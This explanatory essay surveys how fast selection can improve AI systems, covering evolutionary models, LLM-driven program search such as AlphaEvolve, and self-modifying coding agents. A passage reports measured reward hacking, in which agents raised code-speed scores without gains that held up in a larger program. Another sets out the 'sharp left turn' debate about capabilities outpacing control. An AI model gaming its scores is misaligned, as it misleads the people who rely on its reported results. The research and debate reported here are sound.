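Selection among AI systems can be slower than gradient descent and still be much faster than biological evolution. Farmer and Belin (1991) made an early case for this in *Artificial Life*, predicting that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that could reproduce and evolve. They expected these organisms to change extremely quickly because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control.

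Farmer and Belin's precedent was human culture, which they estimated took perhaps fifty thousand years to get people to the moon. They credited its speed to inherited learning and deliberate design, which they also expected in artificial organisms. In their example, a giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful and edits its offspring's genes, rather than lengthening their necks by stretching its own.

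### Where the speed comes from

A program can produce and test a batch of variants in an hour, while a human generation takes about 25 years. But short generations don't give AI an advantage over all living things, because the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes when it has plenty of food.

Developers can also copy a network with every parameter intact, and the number of copies depends only on how many machines are available. A child gets only half of each parent's genes, so a combination that worked well in a parent usually breaks up in the next generation. But exact copying introduces no variation, so it preserves improvements without producing new ones.

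AI populations could also use Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Training changes a runner's heart, but no process in her body works out which genes would have built that heart from birth. A neural network doesn't need that step, because learning changes the same parameters that a developer copies. David Ackley and Michael Littman tried Lamarckian inheritance in a simulated world and, according to a seminar summary from Tel Aviv University, conjectured that it could produce better organisms faster.

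Learning can give living things some help in evolving, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated this and found that organisms that learn can evolve much faster than organisms that don't. An animal born with most of a useful skill can learn the rest, so selection can favor the inborn part even if it would be useless without learning.

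Design matters because random changes to a program usually break it. Farmer and Belin noted that random variation in the computer viruses of their day was almost always destructive. Short generations help little if nearly all the offspring fail. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to improve by design, without waiting for beneficial mutations. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming".

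Farmer and Belin said this advantage depends on a designer understanding the genome well enough to anticipate what a change will do. Developers can often do that for an agent's code or instructions. They mostly can't do it for a neural network's parameters, since nobody can look at seven billion numbers and say which ones to change to make the model better at chemistry. Gradient descent can find useful changes, but that is learning rather than design.

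Developers can also borrow parts from unrelated systems. A search tool, data set or piece of published code can work in AI systems that have no common ancestor, though trained parameters are harder to transfer between unrelated networks. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, but bacteria can pick up genes from distant relatives, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

### A model of three mechanisms

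Lo and Zhao quantify two of these advantages, inherited learning and directed search, by comparing three populations that face the same change in their environment.

To illustrate their abstract model, suppose that every bird nests either on a hill or on a river bank, and that all the birds face the same weather. In a wet generation, the river floods and only the birds on the hill have offspring. In a dry generation, only the birds on the river bank do.

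A lineage that always nests on the hill dies out in the first dry generation, so a lineage does better if only some of its birds nest there. Long-run growth is highest when the share that nests on the hill, f, equals the probability of a wet generation, p. If 60 per cent of generations are wet, the best share is 60 per cent.

Any other behavior costs some growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

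R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their example, the probability of a wet generation rises permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. Birds that keep nesting on the hill 40 per cent of the time then have a regret of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081, so their lineage grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Near the best behavior, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance cuts regret to about a quarter.

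In each of the three populations, one bird in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behavior. The populations differ in what the other birds can do.

Under selection alone, both lineages keep their behavior and only their shares change. In a wet generation, 60 per cent of the adapted birds breed but only 40 per cent of the others, so the ratio of adapted birds to others grows by a factor of 1.5. In a dry generation, it shrinks by the same factor. Six generations in ten are wet, so the ratio gains one net step of 1.5 times every five generations on average. To cut regret to 1 per cent of its starting value, the ratio must rise from about 1 to 10,000 to about 9 to 1. That takes 29 steps, or 145 generations.

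About 115 of these generations pass before the adapted birds make up half of the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It is the −ln p₀ term for spreading a rare variant, expressed in generations. If half the birds had been adapted from the start, selection alone would have needed only about 40 generations to cut regret to 1 per cent.

**Inherited learning.** Now the other birds can learn. In each generation, they close a fraction λ of the distance to the best behavior and pass the result on. Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.10, so the share nesting on the hill goes from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and reaches about 0.58 after 22 generations. Regret is then down to 1 per cent. The birds don't have to wait for a rare lineage to replace them, so it hardly matters how rare that lineage was.

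In directed search, the birds also try out one or more variants of their behavior before learning. Each variant closes a random fraction of the remaining distance to the best behavior, up to a half in this example. An outside evaluator picks the closest one, and the birds learn from there. With one variant per generation, regret falls to 1 per cent in 6.2 generations on average.

The long-run rates in the table measure how fast regret shrinks once the process is well under way. Δ, the regret of the old behavior, is 0.081.

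| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Fall in regret per generation | Generations to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ = 0.162 | 15% | 145 |
| Inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) = 0.211 | 19% | 22 |
| Directed search, one variant | 0.211 + 0.614 = 0.824 | 56% | 6.2 |

The rates for selection alone and inherited learning are quite close, so most of the difference between 145 and 22 generations comes from the rarity of the adapted birds, not from learning being much more efficient.

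The figure for directed search is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the speedup comes from an extra step in the right direction that the model gives the birds every generation. In the long run, this step has the same effect as raising λ from 0.10 to about 0.34. With only one variant, the evaluator always keeps it, yet the time still falls from 22 generations to 6.2. Choosing among five variants reduces the time further to 4.1 generations, among ten to 3.9, and among twenty to about 3.7.

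The gains level off because no variant can close more than half of the distance. If a single variant could close the whole distance, the long-run rate would keep rising with the logarithm of the number of variants. Testing also takes resources. If testing a variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, making five variants per generation uses the fewest resources overall in this example. On a harder problem, where no variant can close more than a fifth of the distance, the best number is three. A developer who only wants to finish early and can test everything in parallel should make as many variants as possible.

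### When the ranking fails

Lo and Zhao prove that learning has a higher long-run rate than selection alone only if λ is larger than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 in their example. The population's average distance from the best behavior is the share of unadapted birds multiplied by how far those birds are from it. Each generation, selection reduces the number of unadapted birds per adapted bird by about 7.8 per cent, while learning reduces their distance by a fraction λ, so the condition is met when learning's reduction is larger.

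A population with both selection and learning doesn't get the benefit of both, because learning weakens selection. Adapted birds spread only as long as they outbreed the others, and their advantage shrinks as the others learn. When the learners have covered half the distance, the advantage is about a quarter of its original size.

If λ is 0.05, the long-run rate with learning is −2 ln(0.95), or about 0.103, compared with 0.162 for selection alone. In a typical run, the share of adapted birds would rise from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 4,400 before their advantage disappeared, and nearly all the adaptation would have to come from slow learning.

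Even so, this population would reach the 1 per cent mark first, in about 45 generations instead of 145, because it has no seed penalty. Selection alone would overtake it only after roughly 300 generations. By then, regret in both populations would have fallen below a trillionth of its starting value, so the lower long-run rate wouldn't matter for most purposes.

When learning was much slower (λ = 0.01), Lo and Zhao's simulated population needed 223 generations, 78 more than with selection alone. A little inherited learning can therefore be worse than none, because it keeps the badly adapted lineage competitive without improving it much.

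The ranking also depends on the size of the environmental change. If the probability of a wet generation jumps from 0.10 to 0.90, Δ is 1.76, and learning would have to close about 83 per cent of the distance in each generation to outpace selection in the long run. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, selection alone would cut regret to 1 per cent in about 7.5 generations. Inherited learning with λ at 0.10 would take more than twice as long. Selection is fast here because a wet generation leaves 90 per cent of the old lineage without offspring.

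A software developer can bear such losses much more easily than an animal population can, so the figure of 145 generations doesn't apply to every kind of selection among AI systems. It applies when better variants spread only by leaving somewhat more offspring, as they would in an open ecosystem or perhaps a market. A developer with a reliable test could examine all 10,000 members and copy only the adapted one in a single generation, though this would take far more testing per generation.

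The model favors learning in this comparison because it leaves out mutation and assumes that learning and search always move in the right direction. If half the variants moved the wrong way and the evaluator rejected them, search would contribute half as much, and the long-run rate would drop from 0.824 to about 0.52, which is still much faster than selection alone. A wrong evaluation target would do more damage, because search would then take the population to the wrong behavior sooner.

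All three mechanisms also reach the same end point. The birds have one number to adjust, and its best value exists from the start. We can use the model to estimate how fast a population adapts to a new situation, but not how fast it could discover abilities that no member has and no evaluator can recognise.

### From generations to years

To compare AI with living things, we have to convert generations into time. The table uses Lo and Zhao's three figures for reaching 1 per cent of the starting regret.

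| Length of a generation | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 3,625 years | 550 years | 155 years |
| 1 week | 2.8 years | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 hour | 6 days | 22 hours | 6 hours |

Directed search makes adaptation about 23 times faster than selection alone. Shortening a generation from 25 years to a week makes adaptation about 1,300 times faster, and shortening it to an hour makes adaptation more than 200,000 times faster. Most of AI's advantage over human evolution would therefore come from short generations. AI systems with weekly generations and no inherited learning would adapt in 2.8 years, while humans with directed search would need 155 years.

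Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would go through 145 generations in two days, three times as fast as AI systems that produce a generation every hour and rely on selection alone. AI would need inherited learning or directed search to evolve faster than bacteria.

Weekly or hourly generations are realistic for only some AI systems. A developer can rewrite an agent's instructions, change its code or fine-tune a small model, and test the result the same day. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, from scratch takes months. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, took about 31 million processor hours to train, or about 80 days on 16,000 processors. If every generation took that long, the three mechanisms would need about 32 years, 5 years and 16 months.

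Cost would be a bigger obstacle. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. At $100 million per model, a population of eight newly trained models would cost $800 million per generation. Twenty-two generations would cost about $18 billion, and 145 generations about $116 billion. The Llama and GPT-4 figures are a few years old, and frontier training runs have generally grown since.

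Developers avoid most of this cost by experimenting on small models. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Quintin Pope, 2023) quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which says extensive tuning isn't feasible for very large training runs. OpenAI instead predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. A population of small models can go through many generations in the time it takes to train one large model, but what works in the small models may not work in the large one.

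Testing also limits how fast AI populations can evolve, because a generation can't be shorter than the time it takes to find out which variants are better. An AI system might propose a new training method in an hour, but if testing it takes three weeks, a generation lasts at least three weeks, and faster proposals would help very little.

### Genes, brains and culture

In his essay, Pope argues that human civilisation appeared so quickly, by the standards of evolution, because of a specific cause that AI development doesn't share. He is criticising an analogy used by some writers on AI safety. They expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in what AI systems can do that outpaces the methods for controlling them, and they often cite the rise of civilisation as a precedent.

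In most animals, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies. Only a slight change in which genes are common carries over. In machine learning terms, the outer loop (evolution) takes one small step, while the results of billions of steps in the inner loop (learning) are lost. But humans teach their children, so part of what each generation learns becomes the starting point for the next.

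Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns becomes a permanent part of culture, about 120,000 updates remain.

The fraction that culture keeps is a guess, and the estimated speed of culture relative to genes is proportional to it. If culture kept only one part in a million, it would still be about 1,200 times faster than genes. The two would be equally fast only if culture kept about one part in 1.2 billion, so his conclusion that culture is faster doesn't depend much on this guess.

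Treating one brain update as equal to one generation of selection is harder to defend. Pope thinks the brain probably gains more per update than evolution does per generation, which would make his estimate too low. But in MacKay's model of sexual reproduction, a genome of a million genes can gain on the order of a thousand bits per generation. If a brain update were worth one bit, culture's advantage would shrink from a factor of 100,000 to about 100, so the larger figure is best read as a rough illustration. History is better evidence that culture is faster, since the fifty thousand years in Farmer and Belin's account are only 2,500 of Pope's generations.

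Pope argues that an AI developer could recreate evolution's problem only by training each system from scratch for billions of steps, deleting it, and using the result just to make a small change to the design of the next. Researchers have tried milder forms of this two-level training, but haven't found much use for giving the inner loop far more computation than the outer loop. In one method, model-agnostic meta-learning, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer loop. Later research removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

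Pope says that the best known way to get a capable system on a fixed budget is to train one big model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. He admits that developers train each new model from scratch and so throw away the computation that went into the old one. But each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would save little.

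If Pope is right, inherited learning would make AI populations evolve much faster than living populations that rely on genes, but it would also leave less for selection to do. AI developers can already build up a great deal of learning inside a single system, and adding a population wouldn't recover anything like the billionfold waste that culture partly recovered.

Pope thinks AI could still speed up sharply by other means. AI systems could contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running a fast cycle of biology experiments. He expects both to produce a smaller leap than culture did.

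The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that these two routes closely resemble culture, since humans also work out how to train other humans and create material to teach them with. If an AI system became as good as a human researcher, ran at the speed of a computer and existed in many copies, he argues, research would surely speed up by orders of magnitude, whether or not anyone had been wasting computation before.

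Mowshowitz also thinks human history must count as some evidence, because if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to develop, we would expect slower progress from AI. Pope answered that culture completely explains the human leap, so the leap would have happened whether or not there is a general tendency towards such leaps, and it therefore isn't evidence for one.

In the same answer, Pope put the optimisation that culture unleashed at about nine orders of magnitude, rather than the five in his original estimate. The larger figure seems to be the full 1.2 billion brain updates, without subtracting what is lost between generations, so his original estimate is the better measure of how fast culture builds up.

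Pope seems right that AI development lacks the particular waste that held back genetic evolution. Mowshowitz's point about research is still good, because the speed of future progress also depends on who does the research and how fast they work. Neither disputes that culture outpaced genes.

Mowshowitz reports a further objection from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that the language models of 2023 couldn't keep learning on their own the way people can, or the way AlphaZero did when it mastered board games by playing against itself. Such a model loses whatever it works out during a conversation unless its developer saves the text and trains on it. Byrnes expected future models to overcome this limit, which would speed up AI progress in a way that Pope's comparison leaves out.

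Pope replied that this kind of learning mostly depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. A mathematical proof in a formal language meets that condition, because a program can check it in seconds. A plan for running a company usually doesn't, because it may take years to find out whether it worked.

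## What does selection add when language models write the variants?

Because random changes usually break a program, developers now have language models write the changes. Since 2024, this has turned evolutionary search into a practical way to make discoveries.

Suppose a programmer wants to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Researchers often test evolutionary systems on this problem. A simple program could place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five and squeeze a small one into a gap, for a total of 2.541. To improve on it, the search repeats four steps:

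1. The search software picks a program from an archive of earlier ones and puts it in a language model's prompt, often with a few other programs and their scores.
2. The model writes a changed version. It might replace the fixed rows with a routine that shifts the circles around and enlarges them wherever there is room.
3. An evaluator runs the new program, checks that the circles fit, and adds up the radii.
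4. The archive stores the program with its score, and later prompts can draw on it.

The software usually picks parents with high scores, but it also picks some unusual ones, because a weak program may contain an idea that proves useful later. Some systems split the archive into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that the descendants of one early success don't fill the whole archive. The best known total for 26 circles is now about 2.636.

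Step 2 separates this method from older evolutionary algorithms. Gradient descent has already trained the model on an enormous amount of code, so most of its changes are ones a competent programmer might try. Picking the best of 800 programs still provides fewer than 10 bits of information, so nearly all the information in a page of new code comes from the model. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes a simple search that proved nine open conjectures with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none of them with two smaller models.

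The same training also limits variation, because a model tends to repeat itself. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that separate requests with similar prompts can return nearly identical programs, since the model answers each one without seeing its other answers. It therefore asks the model for several different programs in a single reply.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, was an early system of this kind. As Lo and Zhao describe it, a language model generated programs, an evaluator scored them, and the search built on the better ones. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025.

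One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. If you divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and subtract every number in the second group from every number in the first, some difference must occur often. The problem is to find how few times the most common difference can occur, as a fraction of n. The best known upper bound for large n was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924.

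AlphaEvolve made larger gains on two problems in analysis, the autocorrelation inequalities. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives the bounds that successive systems reached. On the first inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound from 1.50973 to 1.5053, and a version released about six months later reached 1.50317. On the second, where higher is better, AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Another group then reached 0.9015, and the later version of AlphaEvolve reached 0.9610.

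These are real discoveries, and anyone with a computer can check them. We can't tell from them how much evolution contributed, because Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code and its budget is unknown. People also helped. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers found better ways to multiply matrices partly by adding their own ideas to the code. In a later study of 67 problems, whether the search found a better bound or got stuck could depend on a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem.

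### Agents that rewrite their own code

The evolving program can be an AI agent. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, a language model with software that let it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive of earlier versions examined records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Agents were more likely to become parents if they had high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive kept some chance.

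The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues never changed the parameters of the underlying models, so all the improvement came from the software around them. For example, one agent gained a tool that replaced specific pieces of text instead of whole files. Another change had the agent attempt a task several times and a second model choose the best attempt.

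Making several attempts takes more computation, which probably explains part of the later agents' higher scores. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an unmodified agent made up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in a related test set. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 15.9 to 56 per cent, although a user would still need some way to recognise the right attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. When the original agent wrote every modification, so that improvements in coding no longer helped with the next one, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When they removed the archive and always modified the newest working version, a single bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks.

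However, removing the archive also removed selection by score, because the newest version became the next parent whatever its score. The experiment therefore can't show whether a varied archive is better than keeping only the best agent so far. The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests that variety helped, since two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only the best agent would have discarded both, though it might have found another route.

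*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that evolves a research agent and keeps only the best version. The research agent writes and tests code to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of a predictive model. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the new version replaces the current one only if it earns a higher grade on a fixed set of tasks. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees.

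In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them raised the grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the system, had developed an agent over two years that scored 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites after reading the earlier agents and their grades, and Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test. Neither model's parameters changed.

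The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent alternates between five strategies and reads a short summary instead of the whole history. The summary made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the four benchmarks Srikanth and colleagues used to check the result. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can try more solutions for the same money.

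The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four of those benchmarks, none of which had played any part in selection. One task, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. On that task, the final agent found nearly the same large improvement in all three attempts, while the original and human-designed agents each came close to it at most once.

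The evolved agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains survived when the code became part of a larger program. The original agent's gains did not survive in 55 per cent of 38 tests, compared with 32 per cent for the final agent and 39 per cent for the human-designed agent. The final and human-designed agents differed by only three tests.

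Most other systems of this kind also leave the model unchanged. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the term "recursive self-improvement" in software agents now refers to loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts, tools or memory. They differ mainly in what they can edit and how they choose parents:

- Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains.
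- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because a good coder isn't necessarily good at producing better coders.
- Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers, changes its own tools while it works on a task.
- The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrote their own methods for finding mathematical proofs over 15 generations. The best ones learned to write a complete proof, read the proof checker's errors and repair it, but none developed a lasting map of how the parts of a proof fit together.

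A few systems do train the model. *RSI-Anything* (2026) lists ScienceBuddy, which combines changes to the surrounding software with reinforcement learning, and OpenClaw-RL, which trains the model on feedback from users and tools.

### Would repeated sampling do as well?

A search that tests 800 programs might succeed simply because it tests so many. To find out, Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling prompts the model for many programs, without showing it any earlier ones, and keeps the best. Sequential sampling prompts the model for a batch of programs, then puts a random handful of those that ran without errors into the next prompt, whatever their scores. It therefore has heredity but no selection by score until the search ends.

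They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's maths problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows how often each simple method's bound was better than, equal to or worse than ShinkaEvolve's.

| Method | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Building on earlier programs seems to have helped, but choosing them by score made no clear difference. The pattern was similar in ten machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, the system from which Weco AI derived AIDE²'s starting agent, in two competitions, and sequential sampling did so in six. On ten difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

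Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each maths problem, so luck could have changed some of these results. They expect simple methods to stay competitive at much larger budgets, but the results on one of the nine problems give some reason for doubt. The problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. All three methods tended to start from scratch and found between 402 and 438, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. A long evolutionary search may help on problems like this, where progress means extending a good known arrangement. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell whether the search, the budget or the guidance made the difference.

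Restating the problem had a bigger effect than changing the search method. On another of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement more than ten times as large. People had to find this new formulation, because the search systems can only vary what the evaluator accepts.

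Selection is harder to apply to mathematical proofs because a proof is either right or wrong, so all failed attempts get the same score. To tell them apart, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs and rate them, much as chess federations rate players. Their full system used these ratings to decide which attempts to build on. It could also use AlphaProof, a separate theorem prover, and it solved 9 of 353 open problems that Erdős had posed.

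They then gave these nine problems to a basic agent that shared nothing between its attempts. In each attempt, the agent revised its proof using error messages from Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically. The basic agent solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but cost roughly twice as much on the others they compared.

This comparison somewhat favors the full system, because Tsoukalas and colleagues chose problems it had already solved. The basic agent might have solved others the full system missed. Some of the savings on hard problems may also have come from AlphaProof rather than selection. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full system's advantage to shrink as language models improve.

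### Training the model on the problem

In nearly all of these searches, the model that writes the programs learns nothing lasting from the attempts, because its prompt changes but its parameters stay the same. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead kept training the model while it worked on a single problem. Each run had 50 rounds and cost about $500. In each round, the open model gpt-oss-120b made 512 attempts, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to make the best kinds of attempt more likely. The next round started from promising earlier solutions.

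They compared this with independent sampling and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each method used the same model and the same total of 25,600 attempts. The last problem in the table is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

| Problem | Better if | Best human result | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | Training and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
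| Erdős's 1955 problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Removing noise from cell data | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Evolution beat independent sampling on three of the four problems, and adding training beat both methods on all four. The comparison is probably unfair to evolution, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its attempts hit the model's length limit before they were complete. All the methods got the same number of attempts, but training takes extra computation.

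On Erdős's problem, even independent sampling beat AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.380924. AlphaEvolve used an older model, so some of the apparent progress in evolutionary search may come from better language models.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also separated the effects of selection and learning on one task, speeding up a calculation used to predict protein shapes. The table gives the fastest program's running time in microseconds. "Reuse" means starting new attempts from earlier programs, favoring the fast ones.

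| | No reuse | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Further training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training without reuse barely helped, because the model had to start each attempt from scratch, which limited how far it could get. Reuse without training cut the running time by about 61 per cent, but progress stalled before the program matched the best human one, which took 1,371 microseconds. Only the search that combined training and reuse beat that time.

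Selection and learning each stalled without the other. Reuse gave the model a better starting point, and training improved what the model did with it. This is the most direct evidence so far on what selection adds to learning, and it doesn't fit the idea that selection takes over once learning stops producing gains.

The evidence is thin because it covers only one task, with one reported run per combination. Reuse also combines heredity with selection, and no test had the model build on earlier programs regardless of their speed. Gideoni and colleagues' results suggest that heredity might account for much of the benefit. The exact selection rule mattered less than whether the model reused earlier programs at all. With training, a simple rule that usually picked the fastest program reached 1,329 microseconds, not far behind the 1,203 of a more elaborate rule.

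### From better programs to greater intelligence

A search for this kind of discovery succeeds even if 25,599 attempts fail and only one sets a record, because the evaluator can identify the winner easily and with certainty. General intelligence also includes doing well on unfamiliar tasks, often at the first attempt and with nobody to score the result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method doesn't yet work even for tasks with pass-or-fail scores, because it needs scores that reflect small improvements.

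Self-modifying agents provide better evidence about general ability, because their improvements sometimes carry over to new tasks and models. When Zhang and colleagues ran their agents with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice as much as the original. AIDE² succeeded on a less similar task, weather forecasting, though this still involved improving code against a numerical score.

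All of these agents ran on models whose parameters never changed, so selection found better ways to use abilities the models already had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the scripts that train their own models, but they left this out because it takes so much computation. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision must level off if the set of changes available to an agent stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. On this view, an agent with a frozen model can keep improving as long as it keeps gaining new tools, but it will eventually stop improving if it only rearranges the tools it has.

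For selection to speed itself up, the improved agents must also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the best agent from the first 50 steps of their run do the rewriting. They compared it with the human-designed agent in three runs each, all starting from the same research agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved agent reached that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to show that it was faster.

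The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when agents modified themselves than when a fixed agent made all the modifications. However, the fixed agent was the experiment's deliberately simple starting agent. Selection has therefore produced agents that are better at improving agents than a weak starting agent, but it hasn't yet produced one that is clearly better at this than a stronger agent built by people.

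## Does a superintelligent learning algorithm have to be found by evolution?

The coding agents got better at using their models, but selection didn't change how the models learn. If superintelligence requires a better learning algorithm, someone or something has to find it. For example, people can learn so much in a lifetime because natural selection first produced a brain that is good at learning.

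Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers invest too little in evolution. A child takes a few years to become more generally capable than any machine of 2021, but the genome behind that ability took nearly four billion years to evolve. The two periods differ by a factor of about a billion, yet most research concerns learning within a single system. Hannun anticipates the objection that a year of learning achieves far more than a year of evolution, but thinks the factor is large enough to justify more work on evolution anyway.

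But evolution took four billion years partly because selection is slow, so we can't infer from that figure how long a faster method would need to find an equally good learner.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, bases a research programme on the same history. On what he calls the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have the enormous task of combining them. He proposes instead to build an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for network designs, learning algorithms and environments to learn in. He calls this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced the human mind. He also cites the history of computer vision, where networks that learned their own detectors overtook hand-written edge and texture detectors around 2012.

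Neither Clune nor Hannun claims that evolution is necessary. Clune thought his path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was very unsure. He also points out that reinforcement learning by gradient descent can replace evolution in the outer loop. Hannun concedes that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that people usually did better by designing systems themselves.

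### How much computation evolution used

Several writers have tried to count evolution's computation, because years are a poor measure of a search. The best-known estimate is the "evolution anchor" in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. The anchor adds up the activity of all nervous systems over roughly a billion years, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. The total is about 10⁴¹ operations, or 3 × 10²⁴ per second across all the animals alive at any one time.

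Cotra also estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. By her estimates, evolution used about 10¹⁷ times as much computation as a single lifetime of learning, a much larger gap than Hannun's factor of a billion. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 times the lifetime figure, and the model still fell well short of a human adult in many ways. If her estimate for the brain is roughly right, computers already have enough power to train a mind like ours, but we lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

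In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy noted that nobody has evolved a substantial program from scratch without human help, and concluded that doing so would take too much computation. He draws on an estimate by Landenmark and colleagues that living things contain about 5 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA. If cells were reading all of them at typical rates, they would perform about 10³⁹ operations per second, or about 10⁵⁶ over four billion years.

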